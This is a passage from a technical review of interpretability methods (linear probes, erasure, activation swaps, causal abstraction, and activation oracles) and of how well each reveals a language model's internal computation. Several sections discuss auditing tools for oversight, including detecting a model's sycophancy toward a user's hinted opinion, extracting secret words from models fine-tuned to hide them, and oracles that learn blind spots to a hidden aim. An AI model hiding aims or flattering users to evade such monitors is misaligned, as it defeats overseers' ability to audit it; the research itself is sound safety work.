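The bracket row shows why the control must delete an equal number of random directions. Deleting 100 random directions reduced the transformer's performance by 58.6%, so most of the 93.2% drop might have nothing to do with depth. The contrast was much clearer with only 32 deletions, which reduced performance by 82.9% for the probes' directions and 3.8% for random ones.

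On parity and reordering, nine of the ten combinations lost between 78% and 98%, although deleting a single direction had suggested that the networks hardly used the information. The exception was Mamba on parity, whose four runs differed widely. In one run, erasing 23 directions brought the new probe down to 0.514, but the network lost nothing. Parity may have remained in that network in a form no linear probe can read.

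These results are weaker evidence of necessity than they look, because in 12 of the 15 combinations Jiang reached the limit of 100 deletions before the new probe fell to chance. For example, the LSTM lost almost all its accuracy on parity, but a new probe could still read parity 86% of the time. By Jiang's argument, a drop like that shows only that the network depends on the deleted directions. The clearest evidence comes from the two Mamba-2 cases, where the new probe was close to chance and the network failed.

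Even those cases are limited evidence, because the erased property was the answer the networks had learned to output. On the parity task, Jiang erased it from Mamba-2's last layer, just before the output. Almost any network would fail after that, whatever steps it had taken earlier.

The erasure was less complete in larger models. Jiang fine-tuned two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, whose activations have 768 numbers, and deleted up to 256 directions. On parity, the models lost 71% and 89%, compared with 2.4% and 1.3% when random directions were deleted instead. But the new probe fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs across parity and bracket depth.

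Deleting a probe's direction also did the most harm at a different layer from the one where the probe worked best. For bracket depth in Mamba-130M, the probe was most accurate (99.0%) at the last of 24 layers, where the deletion reduced performance by 0.67%. Four layers earlier, it reduced performance by 46.3%. Pythia-160M had the same pattern. Someone looking for the layer where a model "keeps" a property will therefore find different layers with a probe and with a deletion.

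A drop near zero can also come from how the probe's weights are calculated. Researchers often rescale the numbers in an activation to have equal spread before training a probe, then convert its weights back by dividing each one by the original spread. Numbers that barely vary then get large weights. For Mamba-130M on parity, the activations varied no more along the resulting direction than along a random one, so deleting it barely changed the activations and the drop was only 0.02%. Jiang recommends ignoring single-direction results when the direction carries less than three times the variation of a random one.

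### Setting a property to another value

Instead of deleting a value, a researcher can replace it. To give the activation the value $\alpha$ along the probe's direction, the edit is

$$h' = h + (\alpha - h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

Shifting a model's activations toward or away from a property is a stricter test than deleting the property, because the output has to change in a particular way, not just get worse. In "the author that the critics admire is famous", the main verb "is" agrees with "author", while "admire", inside the relative clause, agrees with "critics". Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) shifted BERT's activations toward or away from "inside a relative clause", and its choice between singular and plural verbs changed as English grammar predicts, which random damage would be unlikely to cause.

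A null result is again harder to interpret. If the activation holds two copies of a value and the researcher edits only one, the later layers may use the other.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022), the best-known success of this method, trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, only to predict legal next moves. The network received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. A probe with a hidden layer could still read the contents of each square from the network's activations, while a linear probe did much worse. As the earlier two-bit example showed, a probe with a hidden layer may do part of the computation itself, so this result alone didn't show that the network kept track of the board.

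The intervention was much better evidence. The researchers adjusted an activation until the probe's output showed that a disc had changed colour, then let the network continue. Its predicted moves mostly matched the legal moves on the edited board, even for boards that no legal game could produce. If the network had stored only the list of moves played and the probe had computed the board from it, the edit would have changed that list, but no list of legal moves leads to an impossible board.

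Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then explained why linear probes had failed. The network stores a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With those labels a linear probe works well, and adding its direction to the activation is enough to change the predicted moves. The earlier probe had needed its hidden layer to compare two bits, "mine or theirs" and whose turn it was, to work out the disc's colour.

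The Othello result is more informative about mechanism than Jiang's erasures are, because the board state isn't the network's output. The network has to compute the legal moves from the board. The studies don't show how it does this, or that it uses the board on every move.

### Swapping activations between inputs

In a swap, the researcher runs the target model on two inputs, a source and a base, and copies part of an activation from the source run into the base run. The new value comes from a real input, so the researcher doesn't have to guess how the model represents 40.

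Suppose the base input is 12 × 3 − 6 and the source is 8 × 5 − 1. If the swapped part holds only the product, the base run should compute 40 − 6 and output 34. If it holds the final answer, the output should be 39, the answer to the source input. A swap can therefore distinguish an intermediate value from an answer shortcut when the two predictions differ. A source with the same product, such as 9 × 4 − 10, is a useful control because the output should stay at 30 if the swapped part holds only the product. An output of 26 would mean the swapped part holds the source's answer.

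Copying a whole activation is a much less specific test. In Mamba-130M, Jiang replaced the activation at one position in the second-to-last layer with one from a source input that had a different label. On the parity task, this restored 97.5% of the difference in score for the source's label, although deleting the probe's direction in that layer barely hurt performance. The activation was nearly sufficient to determine the answer, but the swap doesn't show which of its 768 numbers mattered.

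Researchers narrow this down with a learned alignment map, $\phi$, which rewrites the activation in new coordinates and reserves some of them for each variable in a proposed algorithm. They swap only the coordinates for one variable, then apply $\phi^{-1}$ to turn the result back into an activation. Training adjusts $\phi$ until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new swaps for which the outputs match. If they match for every intervention, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that responds to changes in the same way.

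### Alignment maps that do the computing

Because training adjusts the map until the outputs match, the map can supply whatever the network lacks, just as a large probe can. The extreme case is the earlier result that an unrestricted map can match any algorithm to any network, which Sutter and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The map must be reversible, the network must solve the algorithm's task, and four fairly mild conditions must hold:

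- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- From every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network is wide and deep enough to give each variable its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.

Since each activation belongs to exactly one input, the map built in the proof can write a code for the whole input into every coordinate. A single real number can hold that code when the inputs are countable. The coordinate reserved for the product then determines the product, but only because it determines the whole input.

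A swap produces a mixture, with one coordinate from 8 × 5 − 1 and the rest from 12 × 3 − 6. No ordinary input produces this combination, so the map can send it to any activation. It can identify both inputs from their codes, compute the algorithm's answer of 34, and output an activation that makes the network answer 34. The third condition guarantees that such an activation exists. The network passes the test without computing a product, because the map has done the multiplication and the subtraction.

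The theorem only shows that such a map exists. To test whether training would find one, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first checks the order of the names and then picks one. Non-linear maps matched it perfectly to models with random weights, which can't do the task. On a simpler task, which compares two pairs of vectors, the maps scored over 80% on a random network.

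In a further experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained a network to combine three comparisons using one of two logically equivalent procedures, so they knew which one it used. With a linear map at the second layer, where they had trained the network to encode the procedure's variables, the correct procedure scored close to 100% and the other about 75%. With a non-linear map, the two scores were almost the same, so they gave little evidence of which procedure the network used.

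One reply is to test the map on new material. The maps for random networks had been trained and tested on the same names. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested on different names, non-linear maps no longer matched the random network but still matched the trained one perfectly. This is good evidence that the map for the random network had memorised names. The test helps less with the two equivalent procedures, because non-linear maps matched both of them on new examples.

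Another reply is to allow only linear maps, which can compute less themselves. During training, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, as one would hope. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps for this reason, and the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. A linear map may also miss a variable that the network stores in a non-linear form.

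*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the theorem to an older argument in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any physical object implements almost any computation if one is free to choose how its states correspond to the computation's. The theorem shows that the match remains trivial even under the kind of causal and counterfactual conditions that many people thought would block this conclusion.

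A match under intervention also doesn't show where a variable is. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that locating variables also requires each one to have its own separate block of the network. This condition helps when the blocks consist of the network's own neurons, but an unrestricted map can still meet it by rewriting the activation and then creating suitable blocks.

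### Dormant pathways

Even a linear swap can change the output as expected through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, as Makelov, Lange and colleagues describe in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is −1 or 1 depending on a property, but the later layers ignore it. The second, called a dormant pathway, could change the output but is 0 for every ordinary input.

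Now swap along the direction halfway between them, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, from a source activation $h_s = (1, 0)$ into a base activation $h_b = (-1, 0)$:

$$h' = h_b + \big((h_s - h_b) \cdot v\big)\,v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second coordinate has gone from 0 to 1, so the output changes just as it would if the network used the property. A probe on the first coordinate would be perfectly accurate, and the intervention appears to confirm that the network uses the property. A comparison with random directions doesn't guard against this error, because a random direction in a large activation will rarely combine the two coordinates this way, whereas a trained search selects for any direction that changes the output.

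The remedy is to split the direction into a part that affects the later layers and a part that doesn't, and to swap only the component along the first part. In the example, this swap changes nothing because that component is 0 in both activations. If the network used the property, the swap would still have an effect. The split is straightforward when a fixed matrix comes next, but difficult when many non-linear layers follow.

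Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that some intuitive and desirable explanations would also count as illusions by this definition. They attributed the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their directions. According to Sutter and colleagues, they also argued that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality, so the disagreement is partly about definitions. But for a claim about what the network does on ordinary inputs, it seems enough to check whether the pathway varies on those inputs. In the example, the pathway never varies, so it can't have carried the property.

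The problem also occurs outside dormant pathways. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into something that imitates the proposed variable. With a more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject could appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Finding such a parasite doesn't prove that the real variable is absent, since the network may store it non-linearly. So the paper still recommends more flexible maps when simple ones fail, along with harder tests.

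### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

All these tests change the inside of a network. Another approach is to inspect the unchanged network on familiar inputs and predict what it will do on unfamiliar ones. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) treat correct predictions about unseen data as strong support for a theory, but they add that people can also predict well by fitting a curve to past results they don't understand.

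Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried this on 270 small transformers that classify strings of brackets. In training, every string either had properly nested brackets or had unequal numbers of opening and closing ones. A network could therefore classify every training string correctly by checking the nesting or by counting. Strings such as "))((" separate the two rules, because the counts are equal but the nesting is wrong. When tested on these unseen strings, the networks differed in how they classified them.

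The researchers inspected attention weights, which determine how much each position contributes, only on ordinary strings. In some networks, an attention head (one of several units in a layer, each with its own weights) consistently distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the rest. They predicted that a network with such a head would follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the rule, and the head was present in 68% of the networks that followed it.

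A baseline is as necessary here as it is for probes. In a test on held-out networks, the head predicted the rule with an AUROC of 0.85, but the training settings alone, such as the number of layers, gave 0.95. The settings predicted the rule poorly only when the held-out networks had a combination of settings that was missing from the data. The AUROC was then 0.54 for the settings, which is close to guessing, and 0.73 for the head. This second comparison showed that the head carried information about the rule, which the first couldn't show.

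Li and colleagues also tested whether these heads cause the behaviour, by forcing all attention weights to be equal. This weakened the nesting rule in networks with one type of head but strengthened it in networks with another type, which occurred just as often with the rule. These opposite effects appear when the researchers classify heads by their attention on the unfamiliar strings. When they classify heads by their attention on ordinary strings, as they did for the predictions, equalizing the weights tends to weaken the rule for both types. The conflict between prediction and cause therefore depends on how the researchers classify the heads.

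An intervention's effect on familiar inputs was a poor guide to its effect on unfamiliar ones. Equalising attention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average but had large effects on the new strings, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). A null result on familiar inputs may just mean that the network has a backup that works on those inputs.

The researchers repeated the study with 79 language models that turn statements into questions. An attention head that attended to the main auxiliary verb predicted which models would move the right verb to the front in new kinds of sentence, with an AUROC of 0.76. But removing the head changed almost nothing, so it may be a by-product of learning the rule rather than a part that applies it.

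A prediction test of this kind needs many similar networks and a known list of rules they might follow, which an auditor of one large model doesn't have. The auditor can still derive predictions from an explanation of that model. In the earlier example, a model that reaches 30 by way of 10 should have more trouble with 12 × 5 − 6. If it doesn't, an explanation that mentions the 10 is probably wrong or describes a method the model uses only for some sums.

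## Explainers that answer questions about activations

An explainer that could answer any question about an activation would spare auditors from training a new probe for every property. But it is harder to test than a probe, because it has no single direction to delete, and because a control task would only confirm that a language model with billions of weights can learn almost anything. Researchers have instead looked for questions that it can't answer by recovering the input or by using its own knowledge.

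### How the activation gets in

Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced Patchscopes in 2024. A researcher runs the target model on a text and saves one activation, usually from the last token. The researcher then runs the verbalizer, often a copy of the same model, on a separate prompt, such as "The name of the city is", and replaces one of its activations at a chosen layer with the saved one. The verbalizer continues its computation with the saved activation in place. This needs no training when the two models are the same, because they use the same internal coordinates. If the models differ, the researcher first fits a simple map between their coordinates.

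LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt proposed in the same year, adds training for the verbalizer. The target model reads conversations that begin with a system prompt, a standing instruction such as "Talk like a pirate." The method takes the target's activations from every token position at one layer and inserts them at the verbalizer's first layer. The verbalizer learns to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?"

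Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers of this kind on a wider range of tasks. An activation oracle is a copy of the target model with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the rest stay fixed. Its prompt gives the number of the layer that the activations came from, then one placeholder token per activation, then a question. After the oracle's second layer, each activation $h$ changes the oracle's own vector $r$ at the matching placeholder to

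$$r' = r + \|r\|\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

The formula rescales $h$ to the length of $r$ before adding it. Karvonen and colleagues had first tried replacing $r$, as in LatentQA, but during training the vectors at the placeholders grew to 100,000 times their normal length. Because of the rescaling, the oracle receives only the direction of $h$, so anything the target model encodes in the length of $h$ is lost.

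### What the oracle practises

Karvonen and colleagues trained each open-model oracle on about a million examples:

| Task | Examples | Typical question | What determines the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Which tokens came just before, or just after, these activations? | The surrounding text |
| Classification | 336,000 | Is this statement true? | A label for the text, from one of seven existing datasets |
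| System prompts | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? | The system prompt |

In half of the context examples, the explainer has to predict the preceding words, which is input recovery by definition. In the other half, it has to predict the words that follow. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) points out that these words come from web pages and logged chats that the target model didn't write, so predicting them mostly requires knowing the text so far. The mix has no examples where the answer is an intermediate result that only the target model computed.

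Karvonen and colleagues knew about the shortcut and supplied only one activation in two thirds of the classification examples, because an oracle given the whole sequence can solve many of these tasks by recovering the input. They also have good evidence for including the context task. With the total held at 400,000 examples, a mix with 60% context prediction did better on most tests than a mix with none. Training an oracle to recover text therefore seems to help it answer other questions, though it also makes a correct answer harder to interpret.

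### A reader with only the text

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li and colleagues tested whether a model can do well on the usual tests of verbalizers without being given activations. The questions were factual, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. They gave Patchscopes and LatentQA the activations from a text that named the country or athlete. As a baseline, they gave the text and the question to an ordinary copy of the same model. The table shows the average accuracy over six kinds of question for two 8-billion-parameter models.

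| Method | Llama 3.1 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Patchscopes scored lowest despite generous marking. Following earlier work, Li and colleagues inserted the activation at each of the verbalizer's layers in turn and counted a question as answered correctly if any of the resulting outputs contained the answer.

Results varied by question. On Llama, LatentQA was significantly better than the text-only baseline at naming athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and positions (0.66 against 0.59), but significantly worse at naming the country a food comes from (0.45 against 0.58). Still, a method that read information unavailable in the text should have a clearer advantage.

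The tie shows that a high score on these questions is not evidence of privileged information. It is still consistent with LatentQA using the activations, because the baseline has the same weights as the target model and computes much the same activations when it reads the text.

Li and colleagues then checked whether the activations contain enough of the text for the shortcut to work. They trained separate models on 8.8 million web passages to rebuild a text from its activations at layer 15. An ordinary Llama then answered the same questions from the rebuilt text. When the text was rebuilt from activations at every position, Llama's scores averaged 0.64, again level with LatentQA. With a single activation, scores from the best rebuilt texts averaged about 0.31, somewhat below Patchscopes. But Patchscopes could use many layers, and when Li and colleagues restricted it to one source layer and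 one insertion layer, it averaged about 0.10.

So a verbalizer could reach these scores by recovering the input, though rebuilding the text can't show whether it does. Verbalizers do depend on the activations, if only to identify the country or athlete the question is about. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, its LatentQA scores fell to between 0.00 and 0.20.

### Facts that only one model knows

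A better test needs facts that the text doesn't contain and the verbalizer has never learned. Li and colleagues built such a test, PersonaQA. They invented people, gave each a country and a favourite food, drink, music, sport and board game, and fine-tuned the target model on biographies and interviews until it had learned these facts. The verbalizer, which had no such training, received the target model's activations from a text about one of these people and had to give facts about that person that the text left out.

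The dataset has three versions. In the first, the facts suit the names, so someone with an Egyptian name probably comes from Egypt. PersonaQA-Shuffled assigns the same facts at random. In PersonaQA-Fantasy, both the names and the facts are made up.

Li and colleagues later extended the Fantasy version to 200 people, with at most ten possible values per attribute, and also taught the facts to the verbalizer. Finally, they reversed the original setup by pairing a verbalizer that had learned the facts with a target model that hadn't. The table gives averages over the six attributes.

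| Facts | Which model learned them | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to the names | Target model | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | Target model | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy | Target model | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Extended Fantasy | Both | – | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Extended Fantasy | Verbalizer | – | 0.37 | 0.27 |

LatentQA did fairly well when the facts could be guessed from the person's name, but shuffling the facts removed nearly all of its success. With activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, the verbalizers' answers matched the original, stereotyped facts better than the shuffled ones. The answers described what a person with that name would probably like, regardless of what the target model had learned.

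The bottom row is the strongest evidence against faithfulness. The target model has no information about these people, so a faithful verbalizer should score zero, but both methods scored about as well as when the target model had the facts. Some of these correct answers are probably guesses. With ten or fewer possible foods, a verbalizer that has learned only the list will be right at least a tenth of the time, and Patchscopes gets many attempts per question. But a guess from a learned list still relies on information stored in the verbalizer.

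The zeros in the Fantasy row are weaker evidence than they look. A verbalizer can only report a fact that is in the activation, and the target model may not retrieve someone's favourite food until a question requires it. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on the extended version to test whether the activations contained the facts. It averaged only 0.25, about the same as LatentQA. Their argument that the probe's successes probably come from the activations is fair. But a probe this weak can't show that the activations held much for the verbalizers to miss, a problem the reversed test doesn't have.

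All of these experiments used models of about 8 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues leave open whether larger verbalizers would be more faithful. Their LatentQA verbalizers were also trained only on questions about system prompts.

### What the oracles scored on PersonaQA

Karvonen and colleagues tested their more broadly trained oracles on their own version of PersonaQA-Shuffled, since the original wasn't public. They chose shuffled facts because these use words that a pretrained model has already learned. The target model received "My name is" followed by a name, and the oracle had to give details such as the person's favourite food. Across three open models, accuracy was about 5% for an untrained verbalizer and about 14% for the full oracle. For Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%, but the wider training mix made no clear difference for that model.

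This is some evidence that the oracle reads the facts from the activations, because the text contains only a name and the name no longer predicts the facts. But the gain on the open models is small, and part of it could come from the oracle learning to give short, common answers. Testing the oracle with activations from the wrong person would show how much of the gain comes from this.

Karvonen and colleagues give a reason not to expect a high score. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open questions about these people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, which is close to guessing, so the facts may be hard to find in the activations. Oddly, some oracles did better on the yes-or-no questions than the models whose activations they were reading. These yes-or-no figures may be unreliable, because *trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles*, a replication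 with far fewer trained parameters, reports a suspected bug in how the original code handles the "no" cases.

### Where nearby words don't help

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the released oracles for two Qwen3 models on tasks closer to an auditor's work. On 33 varied problems, 49% of the oracle's replies about the target model's reasoning were too vague to check, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations". Specific replies were often wrong. When the target model was working out how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan, the oracle described it as considering "the number of eggs laid by the first and second hens".

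They then designed three tasks that an oracle can't solve by recovering nearby words.

The simplest task was to predict a number. The target model had to answer an arithmetic problem without writing any steps, and the oracle received the target model's activations from just before the answer. The oracle gave "the number 10" or "value of 12" for problems whose true answers were −8369, 909 and 138. The target model may not have worked out such long sums before it started writing, but the oracle also failed on 1 + 1. Jakkli and colleagues note that the right number could still have ranked high among the outputs the oracle didn't choose, but they didn't check this.

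The second task kept the words fixed and changed the problem that came before them. Jakkli and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact. In one pair, the complete version gave a swimming pool's length and width, and the other gave only its area. They took 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from the target model's reasoning on the complete versions and inserted each one into its reasoning on the matching incomplete version. The phrase's tokens were identical in both, but the activations differed because the target model had read a different problem. The oracle was asked whether the model was missing information, and it gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It wrongly said yes for 59% of the phrases from complete problems, and it never identified the missing fact.

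This is the cleanest result in the study, because a text reader and an oracle that recovers nearby text would both behave exactly this way. However, as with the Fantasy zeros, nobody trained a probe to check whether the activations at those neutral phrases indicated that something was missing.

The third task was to detect sycophancy. The target model judged everyday moral disputes, and Jakkli and colleagues picked cases where a hint about the user's opinion reliably changed its verdict. Its written reasoning defended the new verdict without mentioning the user. Given activations from the whole reply, the oracle distinguished ten cases with the hint from ten without at an AUROC of 0.60. It scored 0.55 at predicting the verdict the model was about to give. With so few cases, neither score is distinguishable from guessing.

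A probe on the same activations scored 0.77, but Jakkli and colleagues acknowledge that they scored it on its own training data. The probe may have memorised that data, so its score doesn't show that the oracle missed signs of sycophancy that were readable in the activations.

### Editing the reasoning

Jakkli and colleagues also asked the oracle why a reasoning model was about to backtrack, for instance just before it wrote "Wait, but let me verify the last step again". About 10% of the oracle's replies across 2,300 such moments were correct and specific. After removing the cases where a language model could give the answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained.

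To see what those successes relied on, they edited the earlier reasoning to give the target model a different reason to backtrack, but kept the tokens at the tested position the same. In one case, the model had checked 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and the edited version checked the last digit instead. The oracle's answer changed from algebraic identities to doubts about the result "beyond the last digit". However, the words "units digit" came immediately before the tested tokens, so the oracle may have picked up those words rather than the model's reason for backtracking.

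The oracle updated its answer correctly in eight of 15 edited cases, each time by repeating a word from just before the tested position. It kept its old answer in five and changed to a wrong one in two. A faithful explainer might also mention the nearest relevant word, so the eight correct updates are ambiguous.

A separate experiment showed that the oracle can answer from information in its own weights. Some Chinese models avoid topics that the government censors, and Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle whether the target model was withholding information about three such topics. The oracle detected the censorship in 5 of 9 attempts with activations and in 7 of 9 without them. It is itself a fine-tuned Qwen model that already contains the censored facts, and its training seems to have made it less likely to withhold them.

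### Results in the oracle's favour

The same study has some positive results. When choosing among four plausible reasons for backtracking, the oracle was right 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the same few tokens. With just 15 questions, that is a difference of about three answers. The oracle was also much better than this baseline at naming the preceding tokens in a chain of reasoning (0.45 against 0.20, where 1 is perfect), which confirms that it is good at input recovery.

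The oracle's detection of faint steering is more impressive. Jakkli and colleagues added a "pirate" vector to the target model's activations, so weakly that the model still gave an ordinary answer about its day. A language model detected nothing unusual in that answer. The oracle described the model as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea and the wonders of the ocean". The answer mentioned neither pirates nor the sea, so the oracle must have got this from the activations.

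This may also explain why oracles are good at extracting secrets from fine-tuned models, if narrow fine-tuning adds a similar constant vector to the activations. In that case, an oracle could be good at reading a strong, persistent theme but poor at reading a passing state, such as confusion about a missing number.

Jakkli and colleagues remain optimistic about the approach and say they may have evaluated the oracles badly or used them for the wrong things. In a later version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, they attribute the failures to training that others could improve.

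### Better training and a disputed score

Bauer and colleagues tried to improve the earlier oracle. They had a language model split the target model's reasoning in two and write questions about the second part. The questions had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. They also supplied activations from five neighbouring layers and doubled the strength of the inserted vector. On their benchmark, where 0 is chance, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new oracles were less vague and invented fewer details. They also report a clear improvement on a test that uses identical tokens from different contexts. The earlier oracle had failed this kind of test in 53 of 54 cases.

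They dispute the sycophancy result too. Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything, so their accuracy can be at chance even when they give "Yes" a higher probability in the cases where it is correct. On a similar task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83. This is a good reason to prefer AUROC, but it can't explain Jakkli and colleagues' low scores, which were already AUROCs. The two groups used different models and cases, and 20 cases are too few to settle the disagreement.

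Even a high AUROC should be compared with the score of a model that reads only the text. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares a newer oracle for Qwen3.6-27B with a more capable language model that read only the transcript, on tests that include sycophancy, lies under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. The oracle had a mean AUROC of 0.796, and the transcript reader had 0.828.

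Bauer and colleagues trained a text-only competitor with the same weights and training goal as the oracle, but gave it the full preceding text instead of the activations. It performed about as well as the oracle. They mention this result only in a footnote, because they ran the comparison once, early in the project, and don't consider it strong evidence. If the result held up, they argue, oracles would be no better than text readers for monitoring. Oracles could still show whether a particular activation contains a piece of information, or help audit a different model. They also found that oracles with extra training on narrow tasks matched linear probes but never significantly beat them.

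The oracles' answers about backtracking improved from 1.26 out of 5 with activations from only the last token to 2.10 with the last 50, enough to outscore a model that read the full text. Activations from more positions may give the oracles more of the target model's state, but they also make the text easier to recover, so the gain alone doesn't show which of these helped.

### Training an oracle not to see

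Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training a weak oracle on the model under audit, a natural remedy, can make it weaker. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hold a secret word (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) and hint at it without saying it. They then trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations, using the same questions and answers for every copy, and asked the oracles to name the secret words.

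| Oracle trained on activations from | Named the exact word | Named it or something close in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

These figures are for models fine-tuned only on the word game. All the oracles did worse on models that had learned to refuse questions about the secret, and the differences were smaller there.

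The likely cause is that every activation in the oracle's training carried a trace of the secret word, such as "leaf", while the correct answers had nothing to do with it, so training rewarded the oracle for ignoring that trace. The effect was specific to the word in the oracle's training. When one model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the oracle trained on the leaf model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the oracle trained on the moon model did the opposite.

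The information did reach the oracle, because a probe on one of its late layers could still identify the secret word far more often than chance. Removing the oracle's extra training from layers 18 to 23 partly restored its ability to name the word, so the training's changes to those layers help to suppress the answer.

Bersia and Gaintseva studied one model and five words, so it is unclear how common such blind spots are. They would matter most for a hidden aim that is active in everything a model does. An auditor who trains an oracle on that model's activations might teach the oracle to leave out that aim. The auditor can avoid this by training the oracle on an earlier version of the model without the aim, but may not have one or know which version lacks the aim.

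### Agreement between repeated answers

Oracles rarely answer "I don't know", so an auditor needs another way to tell whether an answer was read from the activations or guessed. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared several ways on a similar game with 20 secret words, testing four oracles of between 8 and 27 billion parameters on 6,000 questions each. The AUROC below measures how well the confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so an oracle that is right half the time when its confidence is 80% has a gap of 30 points.

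| Source of the confidence | AUROC | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 0.40–0.53 | 56–78 |
| The probability the oracle gave to its answer | 0.67–0.91 | 4–26 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.72–0.89 | 6–18 |
| Probabilities over the 20 possible words | 0.92–0.96 | 8–13 |

The confidence number that the oracle wrote was useless, and one oracle wrote "100" almost every time. It worked much better to ask the same question 20 times with some randomness and use the share of the most common answer as the confidence.

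Scoring the 20 candidate words directly worked best, raising accuracy from 22–43% to 53–65%. In free text, the oracle often repeated a generic word from its question, such as "secret" or "password", even when the right word had the highest probability among the candidates. But direct scoring requires a list of candidates, which an auditor searching for an unknown aim doesn't have.

Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6% of the time on the secret-word game. When they kept only the answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but fewer than a fifth of the questions were left.

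Agreement measures how stable an answer is, not where it came from. In this game, a stable correct answer also suggests that the oracle read the activations, because the text never contains the secret word and an oracle without activations could be right only one time in 20. In other tasks, an oracle that recovers "12 × 3 − 6" and multiplies 12 by 3 itself would give 36 in all 20 samples, even when the target model never computed it. Taking more samples would not reveal a blind spot either.

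### Controls for an explainer that answers questions

Suppose an oracle receives activations from "12 × 3 − 6 =" and the question "Which number did the model compute first?", and answers 36. Before an auditor can treat this as a reading of the mechanism, the oracle should pass these controls on many similar questions:

| Control | What a failure means | What could still explain a pass |
|---|---|---|
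| Remove the activations, or swap in those from 8 × 5 − 1, which should change the answer to 40 | The answer comes from the question or the oracle's own knowledge | Input recovery |
| Give the same question and the full text to a model at least as capable | If the text reader does as well, the oracle's score is no evidence of privileged information | The oracle may be better at using the same text |
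| Use identical text with two target models, one that goes through 36 and one that goes through 10 | The oracle misses a difference in how they compute the answer | It may detect some other difference between the two models |
| Plant a known fact or aim in the target model, including throughout the oracle's training data | The oracle has a blind spot | It may have other blind spots |

Jakkli and colleagues recommend that future evaluations routinely include a run without activations and tasks that an oracle can't solve from nearby text. The run without activations is easy enough to do every time, and would have revealed the problem with the censored topics. Swapping the activations is better still, because an oracle may behave strangely when it gets none.

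The comparison between identical texts comes closest to testing what an auditor wants to know, but it requires two things that published tests have often lacked. Researchers must know the internal difference from another source, such as an intervention on the target model. They also need a probe, scored on new examples, that can find the difference in the same activations. Without such a probe, they can't tell whether an oracle that gives the same answer twice missed the difference or whether there was nothing to read at that position.

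## Explainers trained on behaviour and explainers trained on interventions

When an activation oracle answers a question, nobody can inspect what in the activation led to the answer. Transluce, an AI research lab, tried to fix this by passing everything the explainer learns from the activation through a short list of concepts that a person can check. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting verbalizer, which has a concept bottleneck and learns mostly from ordinary web text. Other researchers train explainers to predict the results of experiments on the target model, which sounds closer to reading its mechanism.

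### How a Predictive Concept Decoder works

The target model is Llama 3.1 8B. At each token, an encoder takes the activation $h$ from layer 15, a vector of 4,096 numbers, and computes

$$h' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b)$$

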